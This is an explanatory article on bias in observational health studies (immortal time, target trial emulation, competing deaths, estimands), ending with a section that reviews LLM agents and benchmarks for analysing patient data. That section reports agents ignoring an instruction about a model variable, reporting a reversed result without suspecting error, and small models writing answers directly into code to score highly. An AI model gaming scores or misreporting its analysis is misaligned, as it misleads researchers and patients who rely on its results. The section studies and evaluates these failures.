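The researchers then applied the earlier studies' methods to the same records, and statins appeared strongly protective. Both analyses used non-randomised data, so the lack of randomisation alone cannot explain the difference in results.

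Results from randomised trials are consistent with the corrected analysis. In 22 trials with 134,537 participants, 3,755 people in the statin groups and 3,738 in the control groups developed cancer, a risk ratio of 1.00 (0.96 to 1.05). The trials lasted about five years, so they cannot rule out an effect that takes longer to appear.

### Designing the trial that nobody ran

Dickerman and colleagues used target trial emulation. The researcher first writes the protocol of a randomised trial that would answer the question, then follows it as closely as the records allow. For statins and cancer, the protocol might look like this:

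| Step | Imagined trial | Health records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with no cancer and no statin in the past year | Diagnoses and prescriptions dated before time zero |
| Treatment strategies | Start a statin now, or don't start one | A first prescription, or none |
| Assignment | At random | By what the patient does at time zero, with adjustment for differences between the groups |
| Time zero | The day of randomisation | The day the patient is eligible and enters a group |
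| Follow-up | Until cancer, death, loss to follow-up or ten years | The same, with deaths from a registry |
| Outcome | First diagnosis of cancer | Diagnosis codes or a cancer registry |
| Contrast | Effect of assignment, or of keeping to the strategy | Effect of starting, or of keeping to the strategy |
| Analysis | Ten-year risks, with death as a competing event | The same, with adjustment for confounding |

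Immortal time disappears because eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up fall on the same day. Requiring a year without statins excludes prevalent users.

Time zero is easiest to find when both groups start a drug. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* (Fu, 2023) gives a protocol for comparing two types of blood pressure drug in advanced kidney disease, using the Swedish registry from the kidney failure study. Each patient's first prescription sets time zero. People who never take a statin have no such date, and choosing one for them after the fact can reintroduce immortal time.

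Dickerman and colleagues solved this by emulating a sequence of trials. If a new trial begins every month, a woman who first takes a statin in July is in the no-statin group for the trials that begin from January to June and in the statin group for the July trial. The analyst then pools the results. This method uses far more of the data than picking one date per person, though it can take a lot of computing.

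One objection is that the July starter still counts as a non-starter in the January trial after she begins treatment, which pulls the estimated effect of starting towards zero. The analysis of people who kept to their strategy avoids this problem and also found no benefit, although its confidence interval was wider.

### Cloning patients when treatment starts later

Sometimes a patient's record at time zero fits more than one strategy. This happens in the first example if the analyst compares "start the drug by the end of year one" with "never start it". Every patient's record fits both strategies at time zero, so the analyst makes two copies of each patient and puts one in each group.

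Each group now has 1,000 people, and 100 die in year one in both. At the end of that year, the analyst censors the copies whose records no longer fit their strategy. In the "start" group these are the 450 survivors who did not start, and in the "never" group they are the 450 who did. The remaining 450 in each group get a weight of 2, to stand in for the ones removed. In year two, 50 of them die, so the two-year risk in both groups is

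$$\frac{100+2\times50}{1000}=20\%$$

The weights are inverse probability of censoring weights, as in the HIV example, except that here the analyst causes the censoring. A weight of 2 for everyone is right only if the people who start the drug resemble those who don't. Suppose instead that 300 of the 900 survivors are frail, and that doctors mostly give the drug to the others:

| | Survivors of year one | Start the drug | Deaths in year two, starters / others | Weight, starters / others |
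|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not frail | 600 | 420 | 21 / 9 | 1.43 / 3.33 |
| Frail | 300 | 30 | 7 / 63 | 10 / 1.11 |

The weighted deaths in the "start" group are 1.43 × 21 + 10 × 7, or 100. In the "never" group they are 3.33 × 9 + 1.11 × 63, which is also 100. Both groups again have a two-year risk of 20%. The method's weakness shows in the frail starters, where 30 patients have to represent 300.

Boyne and colleagues used cloning to study how long patients should have chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer. Classifying patients by how much treatment they received made shorter treatment appear to increase mortality, with a hazard ratio of 3.33. With cloning and weighting, the ratio was 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial. The confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 2.14, so such close agreement was partly luck, although Hansford and colleagues present it as a success.

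A study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer by Kuehne and colleagues is stronger evidence that getting the design right matters. An analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 (0.49 to 0.64), while emulating a trial gave 1.12 (0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the actual trial. Another analysis removed the immortal time by letting treatment status change during follow-up and gave 1.41, so methods that correct for immortal time can still give different answers.

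A simpler option, which needs no cloning, is to change the question and compare patients who have lung surgery at diagnosis with those who don't. But few patients have surgery that quickly, so the answer may be of little use to doctors.

### Immortal time and competing deaths are separate errors

Immortal time bias assigns survival time to the wrong group, while ignoring death as a competing risk gives the wrong risk even if every patient is in the right group. The constant-rate example, with a disease hazard of 0.05 a year and a death hazard of 0.15, can show both errors. Suppose half of the people still alive and free of the disease after one year start a drug that has no effect. The correct design follows both groups for five years from that point. The flawed design follows everyone for five years from the beginning and classifies them by whether they ever started the drug.

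| Start of follow-up | Deaths | Five-year disease risk, users | Five-year disease risk, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Competing events | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Correct | Censored | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Flawed | Competing events | 13.8% | 17.2% |
| Flawed | Censored | 18.1% | 25.3% |

In the second row, the analyst rightly concludes that the drug has no effect but overstates everyone's risk. In the third row, the Aalen–Johansen estimator handles the deaths correctly, but the drug still seems to prevent disease.

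The Kidney Failure Risk Equation has only the error in the second row, because it didn't compare treatments. The lung cancer example can have only immortal time bias, because its outcome is death from any cause, which has no competing risks.

### What the TARGET statement asks for

Readers can check for either error only if a paper describes its design. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues (2025) published a 21-item checklist for this purpose, called TARGET, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. They based it on a review of earlier studies, a survey and a meeting of experts, and a trial run with 108 people. Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference* that the journal PLOS Medicine asks for new submissions to follow it.

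Under TARGET, researchers must state that follow-up starts at time zero, when patients enter their treatment groups, and explain how they assigned each patient. If they compare a treatment with no treatment, they should report when follow-up began in each group. If the treatment strategies look the same at time zero, researchers should name the method they used to separate them, such as cloning.

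The guidance on competing events is weaker. The explanatory notes tell researchers to define these events "when relevant", state how they enter the comparison and give any extra assumptions they require. The notes also suggest showing competing events in the flow diagram. But none of the items mentions competing events, so a researcher who reads only the items could easily overlook them.

### What a better design cannot repair

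Cashin and colleagues do not intend TARGET as a test of whether a study is biased. Even a perfectly aligned study can still be biased by confounding, measurement errors and missing data. In the example with frail patients, an analyst whose records did not show frailty would give everyone a weight of 2. The two-year risk would then be 15.6% with the drug and 24.4% without it, even though follow-up started at the right time. Comparing two drugs for the same condition may reduce this confounding, because doctors have some reason to treat everyone in the study.

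*Association between statin use and risk of incident cancer* (2026) emulated a target trial comparing 1,596 healthy older adults who started a statin with about 11,000 who did not. Although it followed TARGET and accounted for competing events, its subdistribution hazard ratio for cancer over a median of 8.3 years was 0.70 (0.59 to 0.82), well below the 1.00 from the randomised trials.

Deaths from other causes explain little of the low subdistribution hazard ratio here. More such deaths among the starters could lower that ratio, but their cancer rate per person-year was also lower. Starters had 16.0 cancers per 1,000 person-years and the others had 21.6, a ratio of 0.74. People who die stop adding person-years, so extra deaths would not lower this rate as they would the subdistribution hazard. Statins might have a benefit limited to healthy older people, but unrecorded differences between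 starters and non-starters seem more likely.

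## Smoking, dementia and what an effect means when people die first

Deaths from other causes explained little of the low cancer ratio in the statin study, but they can explain all of an apparent benefit if an exposure is deadly enough. Suppose smokers and non-smokers develop dementia at the same rate, 0.02 a year, but smokers die at a rate of 0.06 a year and non-smokers at 0.02. After 20 years, 20.0% of smokers and 27.5% of non-smokers have developed dementia. Smoking seems to prevent dementia because 59.9% of smokers have died without it, about twice the share of non-smokers.

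These figures are correct. The Aalen–Johansen estimator would produce them from a perfect dataset with every death on record. But it is hard to decide whether the gap of 7.6 percentage points (before rounding) is an effect of smoking on dementia.

Rojas-Saunero, Zhou and Mayeda point out in *Causal Estimands for Aging-Relevant Outcomes in the Presence of Death* (2025) that some real studies have also found less dementia among smokers. Abner and colleagues studied a Kentucky cohort in which 20.9% of participants developed dementia and 45.6% died without it. They compared current smokers with people who had never smoked and found a cause-specific hazard ratio of 1.20 (0.50 to 2.87) and a ratio of 0.70 (0.30 to 1.64) from a Fine–Gray model, according to Physician's Weekly. Medical Xpress reported the study in *Study finds no causal link between smoking and dementia* (2019).

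That headline overstates the result, because both confidence intervals include large effects in either direction. For former smokers, the cause-specific ratio was 1.64 (1.09 to 2.46). In the article, Abner argued that deaths should count "when predicting dementia risk", but we can predict well who will get dementia without knowing whether smoking causes it.

### Five effects from one set of rates

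Let $Y$ be 1 for a person who develops dementia within 20 years and 0 for anyone else. Write $Y^1$ for the outcome if that person smokes and $Y^0$ for the outcome if they don't. The total effect of smoking is

$$P(Y^1=1)-P(Y^0=1)$$

People who die before developing dementia count as free of it, so this effect includes any apparent protection that comes from dying early. In the example, the effect is −7.6 points.

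The controlled direct effect compares the same two risks in a world where nobody dies before developing dementia. Both risks are then 33.0%, so the effect is zero.

A newer option comes from Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*. They imagine splitting a treatment into two components, one that acts on the disease ($a_Y$) and one that acts on death ($a_D$). The separable direct effect changes the first and holds the second fixed:

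$$P(Y^{a_Y=1,\,a_D}=1)-P(Y^{a_Y=0,\,a_D}=1)$$

People still die in this comparison, but at the same underlying rate on both sides. The separable indirect effect changes only the component that acts on death. A direct and an indirect effect add up to the total effect, provided that the other component is held at the right level in each.

The survivor average causal effect covers only people who would not die first whether or not they smoked. The rates in the example do not determine this effect or even the size of that group. Since 40.1% of people would avoid dying first as smokers and 72.5% as non-smokers, the share who would avoid it in both cases could be anywhere from 12.6% to 40.1%.

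Finally, the analyst can change the outcome to "dementia or death, whichever comes first". This outcome occurs in 79.8% of smokers and 55.1% of non-smokers, so smoking now looks very harmful.

Both direct effects are zero here because smoking does not change the dementia hazard. Suppose instead that smoking raises this hazard from 0.02 to 0.03. The table shows the 20-year dementia risk for each combination of hazards, with differences calculated before rounding.

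| Death hazard | Dementia hazard of smokers (0.03) | Dementia hazard of non-smokers (0.02) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in smokers (0.06) | 27.8% | 20.0% | 7.9 points |
| As in non-smokers (0.02) | 37.9% | 27.5% | 10.4 points |
| Nobody dies first | 45.1% | 33.0% | 12.2 points |

The first two rows give the separable direct effects, and the third gives the controlled direct effect. The total effect compares real smokers, at 27.8%, with real non-smokers, at 27.5%. This effect is almost zero even though smoking raises the dementia hazard by half, because smoking also kills some people before they can develop dementia, which offsets the extra cases.

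### What each effect requires

A randomised trial with complete follow-up is enough to estimate the total effect, because the analyst can compare the proportions in each arm who develop dementia. Comparing the proportions who either develop dementia or die gives the effect on the composite outcome.

Even a perfect trial is not enough to estimate the controlled direct effect, because randomisation makes the groups alike at the start but deaths are not randomised. Young and colleagues show that the analyst must also have measured the shared causes of death and dementia, including those that change during follow-up. Many trials measure such causes only at the start.

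Estimating separable effects also requires data on those shared causes, as well as two conditions that link the imagined treatments to the real data. Among people who are alive, free of dementia and alike on the recorded variables, the component that acts on death must not change the dementia hazard, and the component that acts on dementia must not change the death hazard. If both conditions hold, the analyst can put one group's dementia hazard and the other group's death hazard into the formula for cumulative incidence, as in the first two rows of the table.

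The treatment's biology determines whether anyone could split it. Stensrud and colleagues discuss statins, which may lower both mortality and dementia risk by lowering cholesterol. To separate the two effects, they imagine a surgical implant that routes cholesterol around the brain's small vessels. The implant's effect is well defined, but it is hard to judge whether current statin data meet the conditions for estimating it.

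Smoking presents a similar problem because it damages blood vessels, which can lead to a fatal heart attack or to dementia. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) extends the method to treatments that affect shared causes such as this damage. The separable effects then can't be cleanly divided into one that does not act through death and one that acts only through it.

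To estimate the survivor effect, an analyst would need to know whether the same person would die before developing dementia both as a smoker and as a non-smoker. No study can observe both, so estimating the effect requires untestable assumptions even in a perfect trial.

### Estrogen and prostate cancer

In an old trial, doctors randomly assigned men with prostate cancer to a high dose of estrogen (125 men) or a placebo (127 men). Estrogen suppresses testosterone, which slows the cancer, but it also promotes blood clots. Prostate cancer killed 26 men in the estrogen group and 35 in the placebo group. Other causes killed 63 men in the estrogen group and 54 in the placebo group, so the total was 89 deaths in each.

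Young and colleagues estimated that estrogen lowered the five-year risk of dying of prostate cancer by six or seven percentage points, depending on the method, and raised the risk of dying of something else by eight to twelve. When they estimated the effect as if nobody died of other causes, the reduction was only one to three points. They concluded that the apparent protection might be due to the extra deaths from other causes.

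Stensrud and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from the same trial. They estimated the risk of prostate cancer death under a hypothetical drug that has estrogen's effect on the cancer but no effect on other deaths. One of their two methods gave a three-year risk of 21% with placebo, 14% with estrogen and 15% with the hypothetical drug. On these figures, slowing the cancer accounted for about six of the seven percentage points by which estrogen reduced the risk.

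The two results are for different lengths of follow-up, so the choice of effect is only one possible reason they disagree. Chance is another, since all of Young and colleagues' confidence intervals were compatible with no effect. But Stensrud and colleagues' question is easier to test. No trial could prevent every death from other causes, but a trial could compare estrogen with one of the existing drugs that stop testosterone production without estrogen's cardiovascular risk.

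Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2025), in *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics*, compared the two direct effects at the same time points. The estimates were similar for the first two years, but then those for the controlled effect became more extreme. Its confidence intervals were also wider. In the controlled-effect analysis, one man counted as 14.4 men to stand in for those who had died, while the largest weight in the separable-effect analysis was 3.4.

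Kawahara and colleagues also found that the two effects can have opposite signs, although in their calculations this happened only when both were small. Suppose a drug raises the dementia risk of healthy people by four percentage points and lowers that of frail people by six, and each group is half the population. If nobody dies, the drug lowers the average risk by one point. If 80% of the frail people die first and no healthy people do, few frail people are left to benefit, and the separable direct effect is an increase of 1.4 points.

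### Quitting smoking in the Rotterdam Study

In *Considering Questions Before Methods in Dementia Research*, Rojas-Saunero, Young and colleagues (2023) estimated the total effect and the controlled direct effect of quitting smoking. They used the Rotterdam Study, a Dutch cohort with almost complete records of dementia and death. Its participants included 2,607 former and 1,572 current smokers who were between 55 and 70 and free of dementia when they enrolled. Over 20 years, 368 of these people developed dementia and 1,318 died.

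For the total effect, the researchers weighted the two groups to make them similar in age, sex, education and a gene variant that raises the risk of dementia, then used the Aalen–Johansen estimator. For the controlled direct effect, they censored people at death and gave more weight to survivors who resembled those who had died. These weights were also based on measurements made during follow-up, such as blood pressure, and on diagnoses such as cancer, stroke and diabetes.

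| Effect of quitting on 20-year risk | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, total effect | +2.1 | −0.1 to 4.2 | 1.21 |
| Dementia, if nobody died first | −2.7 | −6.1 to 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Death from any cause | −17.4 | −20.5 to −14.2 | 0.68 |

Quitting appears to raise the risk of dementia slightly or lower it slightly, depending on the question asked. Both intervals include zero, so the study does not establish either effect. The effect on death is far clearer. If the estimates are right, every 1,000 smokers who quit would have 21 more cases of dementia and 174 fewer deaths over 20 years.

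The differences and ratios together imply that about 10% of current smokers would develop dementia in the real world and about 19% would if nobody died first. Nearly half of the cases in the second figure could therefore never have been observed. Estimating them requires assuming that people who died would otherwise have had the same dementia risk as similar survivors. The adjustment left out factors such as alcohol and exercise. If unrecorded factors made people prone to both dementia and early death, the estimate would be too low for both groups. It would probably be furthest off for current smokers, because more of them died, so the benefit of quitting would be larger than 2.7 points.

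Rojas-Saunero and colleagues present the study as an illustration and list other weaknesses. Former smokers had quit before follow-up began, so the study has the same kind of starting-point problem as the studies of long-term statin users. Former smokers also had more heart disease at enrolment than current smokers (8.7% against 4.6%), perhaps because illness had made some quit. The estimate of the total effect did not adjust for this.

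The researchers did not estimate the other effects. They expected an effect on the composite of dementia or death to reflect mainly smoking's large effect on mortality. They doubted that a survivor effect would be useful, because nobody can tell who belongs to the group and the group may not exist.

### Hazards for studying causes

Many statisticians recommend cause-specific hazards for research into the causes of disease. In the first example, the cause-specific hazard ratio for dementia is 1, which correctly shows that smoking does not make living people develop dementia faster. The total effect of −7.6 points could mislead a biologist into looking for a protective chemical in tobacco. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* adds that cause-specific hazards do not depend on an imaginary world without competing events.

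Young and colleagues object that a hazard ratio compares only people who are still alive and free of the disease, and that smoking affects who those people are. Suppose half the population is frail, with a dementia hazard of 0.03 a year instead of 0.01. Smoking changes nobody's dementia hazard, but it raises frail people's death hazard from 0.02 to 0.10 and leaves everyone else's at 0.02. By year 10, frail people make up 45% of the non-smokers still at risk and 27% of the smokers. The dementia hazard is then 0.0190 among non-smokers and 0.0154 among smokers, a ratio of 0.81. By year 20, the ratio is 0.69.

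An analyst with data on frailty could compare frail smokers with frail non-smokers and find a ratio of 1. Without those data, randomising people to smoke would not help, because the groups become different only after the study starts. The lack of data on frailty would also bias estimates of both kinds of direct effect.

Rojas-Saunero and colleagues reviewed studies of the causes of dementia and found that the vast majority reported cause-specific hazard ratios without interpreting or justifying them. Most did not report how many participants had died.

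### Cumulative incidence for prediction and planning

A health service planning dementia care needs to know how many people will live long enough to develop the disease. In the first example, that is 200 of every 1,000 smokers and 275 of every 1,000 non-smokers. A successful campaign against smoking would therefore increase the need for dementia care, and planners should know this whatever the biological reason.

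Cumulative incidence can make a harmful treatment look effective, as in the earlier example of a useless cancer treatment that caused fatal heart disease. Young and colleagues point out that also reporting the treatment's effect on the competing event would expose the problem. But when both effects are moderate, this would not show how much of the apparent benefit was due to the extra deaths.

### Direct effects for mechanism

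The controlled and separable direct effects both aim to remove that contribution. A practical advantage of the controlled effect is that familiar software can estimate it. It is also the largest effect on dementia in the table above, because no deaths hide the extra cases.

The weakness of any estimate for a world without death is that nobody can say how to prevent all the deaths. For that reason, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, consider this kind of effect often of no practical interest. Kawahara and colleagues found almost no difference between the two direct effects when the competing event is rare, so the choice between them matters little in such cases.

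Separable effects don't require imagining a world where nobody dies, but they do require a believable way to split the treatment, so they are most useful to someone developing a new version of a drug, as with estrogen. Nicotine products might separate some of smoking's harms, but not those that reach both the heart and the brain through the blood vessels.

### Composites for simplicity

A composite outcome of dementia or death requires no imaginary treatments, and it leaves no competing event because death is part of the outcome. According to *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, a composite is appropriate when both events are undesirable and the treatment is likely to move them in the same direction. A patient who wants to stay alive and free of dementia may well care about exactly this outcome.

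A composite gives equal weight to an early dementia diagnosis and a death. In the first example, it puts the harm from smoking at 24.7 points, all due to deaths. A reader who saw only the composite could wrongly conclude that smoking damages memory. If a treatment moves the two events in opposite directions, the composite can hide both effects. In the estrogen trial, each group had 89 deaths, which gives almost no sign that the drug did anything.

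### How ICH E9(R1) treats death

Drug regulators and companies agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which finished its guideline on estimands, E9(R1), in 2019. The FDA's version, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), is meant mainly for randomised trials, but its principles also apply to observational studies.

The guideline is built around intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect either the meaning of the outcome or whether it exists at all. Death is one. Leaving the study is not, and the guideline treats it as a problem of missing data. Researchers can choose among five strategies for an intercurrent event:

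| Strategy | Applied to death in a dementia trial |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Ignore the death and use later measurements, which do not exist |
| Hypothetical | Dementia risk in a world where people do not die first |
| Composite variable | Dementia or death |
| While alive | Dementia up to the time of death |
| Principal stratum | Dementia among people who would survive under either treatment |

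The guideline rules out the first strategy for death and presents death as perhaps the clearest case for a composite strategy. Anyone who chooses the hypothetical strategy has to describe the scenario they have in mind. The guideline does not list separable effects as a strategy.

The "while alive" strategy can be read in two ways. Hernán and colleagues interpret it as discarding what happens after death, which in effect estimates the risk if deaths were preventable. But the guideline also applies the strategy to whether an event occurs before death, so an analyst could reasonably count people who die without dementia as dementia-free, which gives the total effect. In the first example, the two readings give effects of zero and −7.6 points.

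Hernán and colleagues also object to listing intercurrent events before defining the outcome. A death from cancer is a competing event if the outcome is cardiovascular disease, but if the outcome is cardiovascular disease or death, it is part of the outcome and needs no further strategy. Hernán and colleagues would start with the protocol of a target trial, as in the statin study, and state there how the comparison accounts for competing events.

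The guideline does not specify when researchers must name death. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of requests for clarification, notes that death is clinically relevant in many trials where few people are likely to die. It reports no consensus on whether this requirement should depend on how often death occurs or on its clinical relevance.

### State the question before automating the analysis

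Software will return a number for any of these effects. Before anyone lets it choose a method, they should complete this sentence:

*Among [these people], how would the risk of [this outcome] within [this time] differ between [one strategy] and [another], if we treat people who die first as [...]?*

The last blank determines the effect:

- "Free of the outcome" gives the total effect.
- "Having had the outcome" gives the composite.
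- "Kept alive by" a named intervention gives the controlled direct effect. If nobody can name the intervention, the question is not ready.
- "Dying at the rate they would under" one of the two strategies gives a separable direct effect, provided that someone can explain how to split the treatment.

For a prediction, the user asks for the risk itself, without comparing strategies, and has people who die first counted as free of the outcome. The instructions should always ask for the number of deaths too, and for the effect on death if the question compares strategies. Otherwise, a reader might learn only that quitting smoking raised the risk of dementia by 2.1 percentage points, and decide to keep smoking.

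## Language-model agents that analyse patient records

An agent given a fully stated question still has to choose a method and write code to carry it out. Wu, Fu and colleagues at University College London tested planning and coding separately in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026). The agent planned well, but its code often departed from the plan.

### Twenty-seven runs with a known answer

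Wu and colleagues used a published study of 7,802 eyes with wet macular degeneration, a disease of old age that destroys central vision. Doctors at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London treated the eyes with injections between 2008 and 2020. The study had three outcomes: the time until the patient could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart with that eye, how long sight stayed at that level, and the time until it fell to 35 letters or fewer. Its data and code are public, so the researchers could compare the agent's numbers with the original ones.

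The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6; newer models are now more capable. In nine runs it proposed research questions. In another nine it wrote an analysis plan from the definitions of the three outcomes and carried it out. In the last nine it carried out a plan the researchers supplied. Each set of nine covered three modes, ranging from an ordinary chat to largely independent work on the user's computer.

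All nine of the agent's plans included Kaplan–Meier curves and Cox regression, as in the original study. All nine also proposed a Fine–Gray model and a landmark analysis, a standard remedy for immortal time that starts follow-up at a fixed later date and groups patients by what happened before it. However, Wu and colleagues report no results from a Fine–Gray model, so their study does not show whether the agent could have fitted one correctly.

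For the first outcome, the original study included 5,978 eyes. Each extra five letters of visual acuity at the start multiplied the rate of reaching 70 letters by 1.434.

| | Agent wrote the plan | Researchers supplied the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Correct number of eyes | 2 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Hazard ratio within 1% of the original | 7 of 9 | 4 of 8 |

When the agent worked from its own plan, seven runs included 5,794 eyes, 184 too few. In six of them, the researchers traced the error to a strict inequality, which means "more than" instead of "at least". Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the error, because the agent made it each time. In a study of very ill patients, the same error could exclude everyone who died on the day follow-up began.

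A detailed plan fixed most of the cohorts, but the agent then made a different mistake. Every run that split follow-up into intervals, as the plan described, included the number of injections in the Cox model, even though the agent had been instructed to leave it out and given the reason. In half of the completed runs, the hazard ratio was 12% to 15% too low. An eye receives more injections the longer it stays in follow-up, so this variable can cause the same problem as years of statin use did in the cancer studies.

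In one run the agent switched from R to Python and split follow-up too finely, which produced 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949. The C-index rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so the model looked better than the original. The same run reversed the direction of another result. The agent wrote that patients with better sight at the start "paradoxically" kept good sight for less time, and did not suspect an error.

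In the original runs, the agent never tested whether the hazard ratios stayed constant over time, as Cox regression assumes. When the researchers later asked for these checks, the agent did them in 17 of 18 runs. The researchers also found that the published analysis violated this assumption and did not account for the correlation between two eyes of the same patient. An agent could therefore have reproduced every published number while repeating the original study's mistakes.

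### Stopping treatment and dying

The agent most often suggested the Fine–Gray model for the fall to 35 letters, and it named stopping treatment as the competing event. Treating it as one is wrong if the question is how many eyes lose their sight, because an eye can still deteriorate after the injections end.

Suppose that eyes fall to 35 letters at a rate of 0.05 a year, that patients stop treatment at a rate of 0.15 a year, and that stopping does not change the rate of sight loss. Within five years, 22.1% of eyes will fall to that level, but an analyst who counts stopping as a competing event gets 15.8%. The constant-rate example with deaths gives the same two figures, but here the larger one is correct. If sight deteriorates faster without treatment, the true risk is higher than 22.1%.

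Stopping treatment counts as a competing event if the question is how many eyes lose their sight *during* treatment. Otherwise, the analyst should keep following patients who stop the injections. If they also stop coming to the hospital, they are lost to follow-up, and that loss may well be informative because some patients leave when treatment no longer helps them.

Death is a competing event for sight loss and is common at the ages when people get this disease, but Wu and colleagues do not discuss it. The completed runs almost exactly reproduced the published median time to 35 letters, about 8.65 years. Patients who die stop having hospital visits, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate behind this figure probably censors them. In that case, half the eyes would fall to 35 letters within 8.65 years if no patient died first. If the rate of sight loss is constant and 5% of patients die each year, about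 42% of eyes would actually fall to 35 letters in that time.

### Benchmarks that reward agreement with published papers

A single dataset cannot show how an agent performs on other studies. *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces RWE-bench, a much larger test built from 162 published studies that all used MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. For each study, the agent receives the paper's aims and methods and access to the raw database. It has to find the right patients, run the analysis and report the results.

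The agent first answers multiple-choice questions about the findings. If it chooses correctly, it fills in the numbers. It succeeds at a study only if every choice is right, every estimated ratio matches the paper's in direction and statistical significance, and every p-value falls on the same side of 0.05 as the published one.

The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 39.9% of the studies. The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 30.9% with the best of three such programs and 1.2% with the worst, partly because it kept stopping after the first answer to ask whether to continue. Newer models have replaced all the ones Li, He and colleagues tested, so these percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

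The scoring method matters more here, because an agent can overstate patients' risks and still succeed. In Barberio's comparison of two blood pressure drugs, censoring deaths raised the estimated risks but didn't change the direction or significance of the difference, so either analysis would pass RWE-bench. In the Kentucky study of smoking and dementia, the direction depended on the method, with a cause-specific hazard ratio of 1.20 and a Fine–Gray ratio of 0.70. If a paper reported 1.20 as the effect on a patient's risk, an agent that corrected the analysis and reported 0.70 would fail.

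The newest models do far better on a similar test. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) uses 25 studies that first appeared between July and September 2026, after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. The agent receives only a research question, the name of a public data source and an answer format, so it must download the data and choose a method itself. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 94.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93.3%. The best model with public weights, GLM 5.3, passed 81.3%.

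The jump from 39.9% does not measure progress directly, because the tasks differ and BioStudyBench scores only the main result. An agent passes if its estimate falls within the paper's 95% confidence interval or, if the paper reports only an association, if its finding has the same direction and significance.

An agent that mishandles deaths can pass if the study is small or if the paper made the same mistake. In the constant-rate example, a study of 100 people that counted deaths correctly would report a risk of about 16%, with an interval from 9% to 23%. An agent that censored the deaths would report 22.1%, which is inside that interval, and pass. If a study of 1,000 people had wrongly reported 22.1%, its interval would run from 19% to 25%, and an agent with the correct answer of 15.8% would fail.

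Li, Karim and Gensbigler acknowledge that a wrong analysis can match a paper's result and a defensible one can fail to. They also found that agreement on direction and significance is weak evidence that a model analysed any data. When they gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 new papers, and no data, it matched the direction and significance of 83% of the non-null findings.

### How often the published papers are wrong

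A benchmark based on published papers can be no better than those papers. In *Competing risks and the clinical community*, Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011) reviewed 50 studies from leading general medical journals such as *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. The studies dated from 2007 to 2010 and concerned diseases typical of old people or people with several illnesses.

In 37 of the 50 studies, death could prevent at least one of the outcomes. The reviewers found a problem with competing risks in 35:

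- 24 presented Kaplan–Meier estimates that censored competing deaths.
- 18 either did not report these deaths or gave a count without analysing them.

Only ten of the 50 studies used methods designed for competing risks, and five of them still showed Kaplan–Meier curves that censored the deaths. Just two studies used cumulative incidence where it was needed.

The reviewers chose diseases for which competing deaths are common, so 70% is not an estimate for medical research as a whole. The review is also old, and practice may have improved since, but the more recent reviews of COVID-19 drug studies and dementia research, described earlier, found similar neglect.

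The share of flawed papers among the 162 in RWE-bench could be higher or lower than in Koller's sample. If a paper censored competing deaths, the agent receives that mistake as an instruction in the methods section and earns credit for repeating it.

### Simulated patients and planted errors

Developers can avoid relying on published papers by creating data with a known answer. In *DrugTargetWorld*, Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 populations of 54,000 people and asked agents to find which proteins cause heart disease. The data include genes, 2,941 proteins, heart scans, medical records and deaths. Each population also contains several of nine planted traps, many of which make a harmless protein look like a cause.

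Across 60 runs per model, Claude Opus 5 averaged 40.0 points out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 35.4. Both found 64% of the true causes. But no model averaged more than 2.9 of the 15 points for explaining why other proteins only looked like causes, even though the instructions listed the five possible types of bias.

None of the nine traps involves censoring, competing deaths or loss to follow-up. The closest trap is a protein that improves the heart scans but increases deaths from heart disease. Opus 5 named it as a cause in 44 of its 60 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25. They usually warned that a drug acting on it would shorten lives, but Opus 5 recommended it as beneficial in six runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in five. This trap tests whether an agent checks survival before recommending a treatment. An agent could pass and still miscalculate the risk of a heart attack when many patients die of something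 else.

In another trap, both severe disease and a particular protein make people more likely to have a scan, so the two appear related among those scanned. A similar bias arises when only survivors can join a study. All the models avoided this trap in more than 90% of runs, but that does not show that they would recognise the same problem when death determines who is in the data.

Even when the true answer is known, a high score does not guarantee sound analysis. In two runs, small models named exactly the right proteins after only looking for correlations. They had also written part of their answers directly into the code instead of calculating them. Each run scored 75, far above the best model's average. Margolis and colleagues explain that the score depends on the final claims, regardless of the analysis behind them.

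In *SLEUTHBENCH*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in real tables about subjects such as house prices, bicycle rentals and factory energy use. Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, analysed the tables in Python. On average, they correctly answered 83.8% of questions about data quality, such as which label stands for missing values, but only 41.9% of questions about how the variables affect the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 71.9% of the second kind correctly.

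The tables contain no patients or follow-up times, so the test does not cover censoring, but one data-quality task resembles informative loss to follow-up. The researchers take rows with unusually high or low outcomes and give them a new, ordinary-looking category label. The agent has to notice that the label hides missing values and that these are related to the outcome. The end of enrolment in a claims database presents a similar problem.

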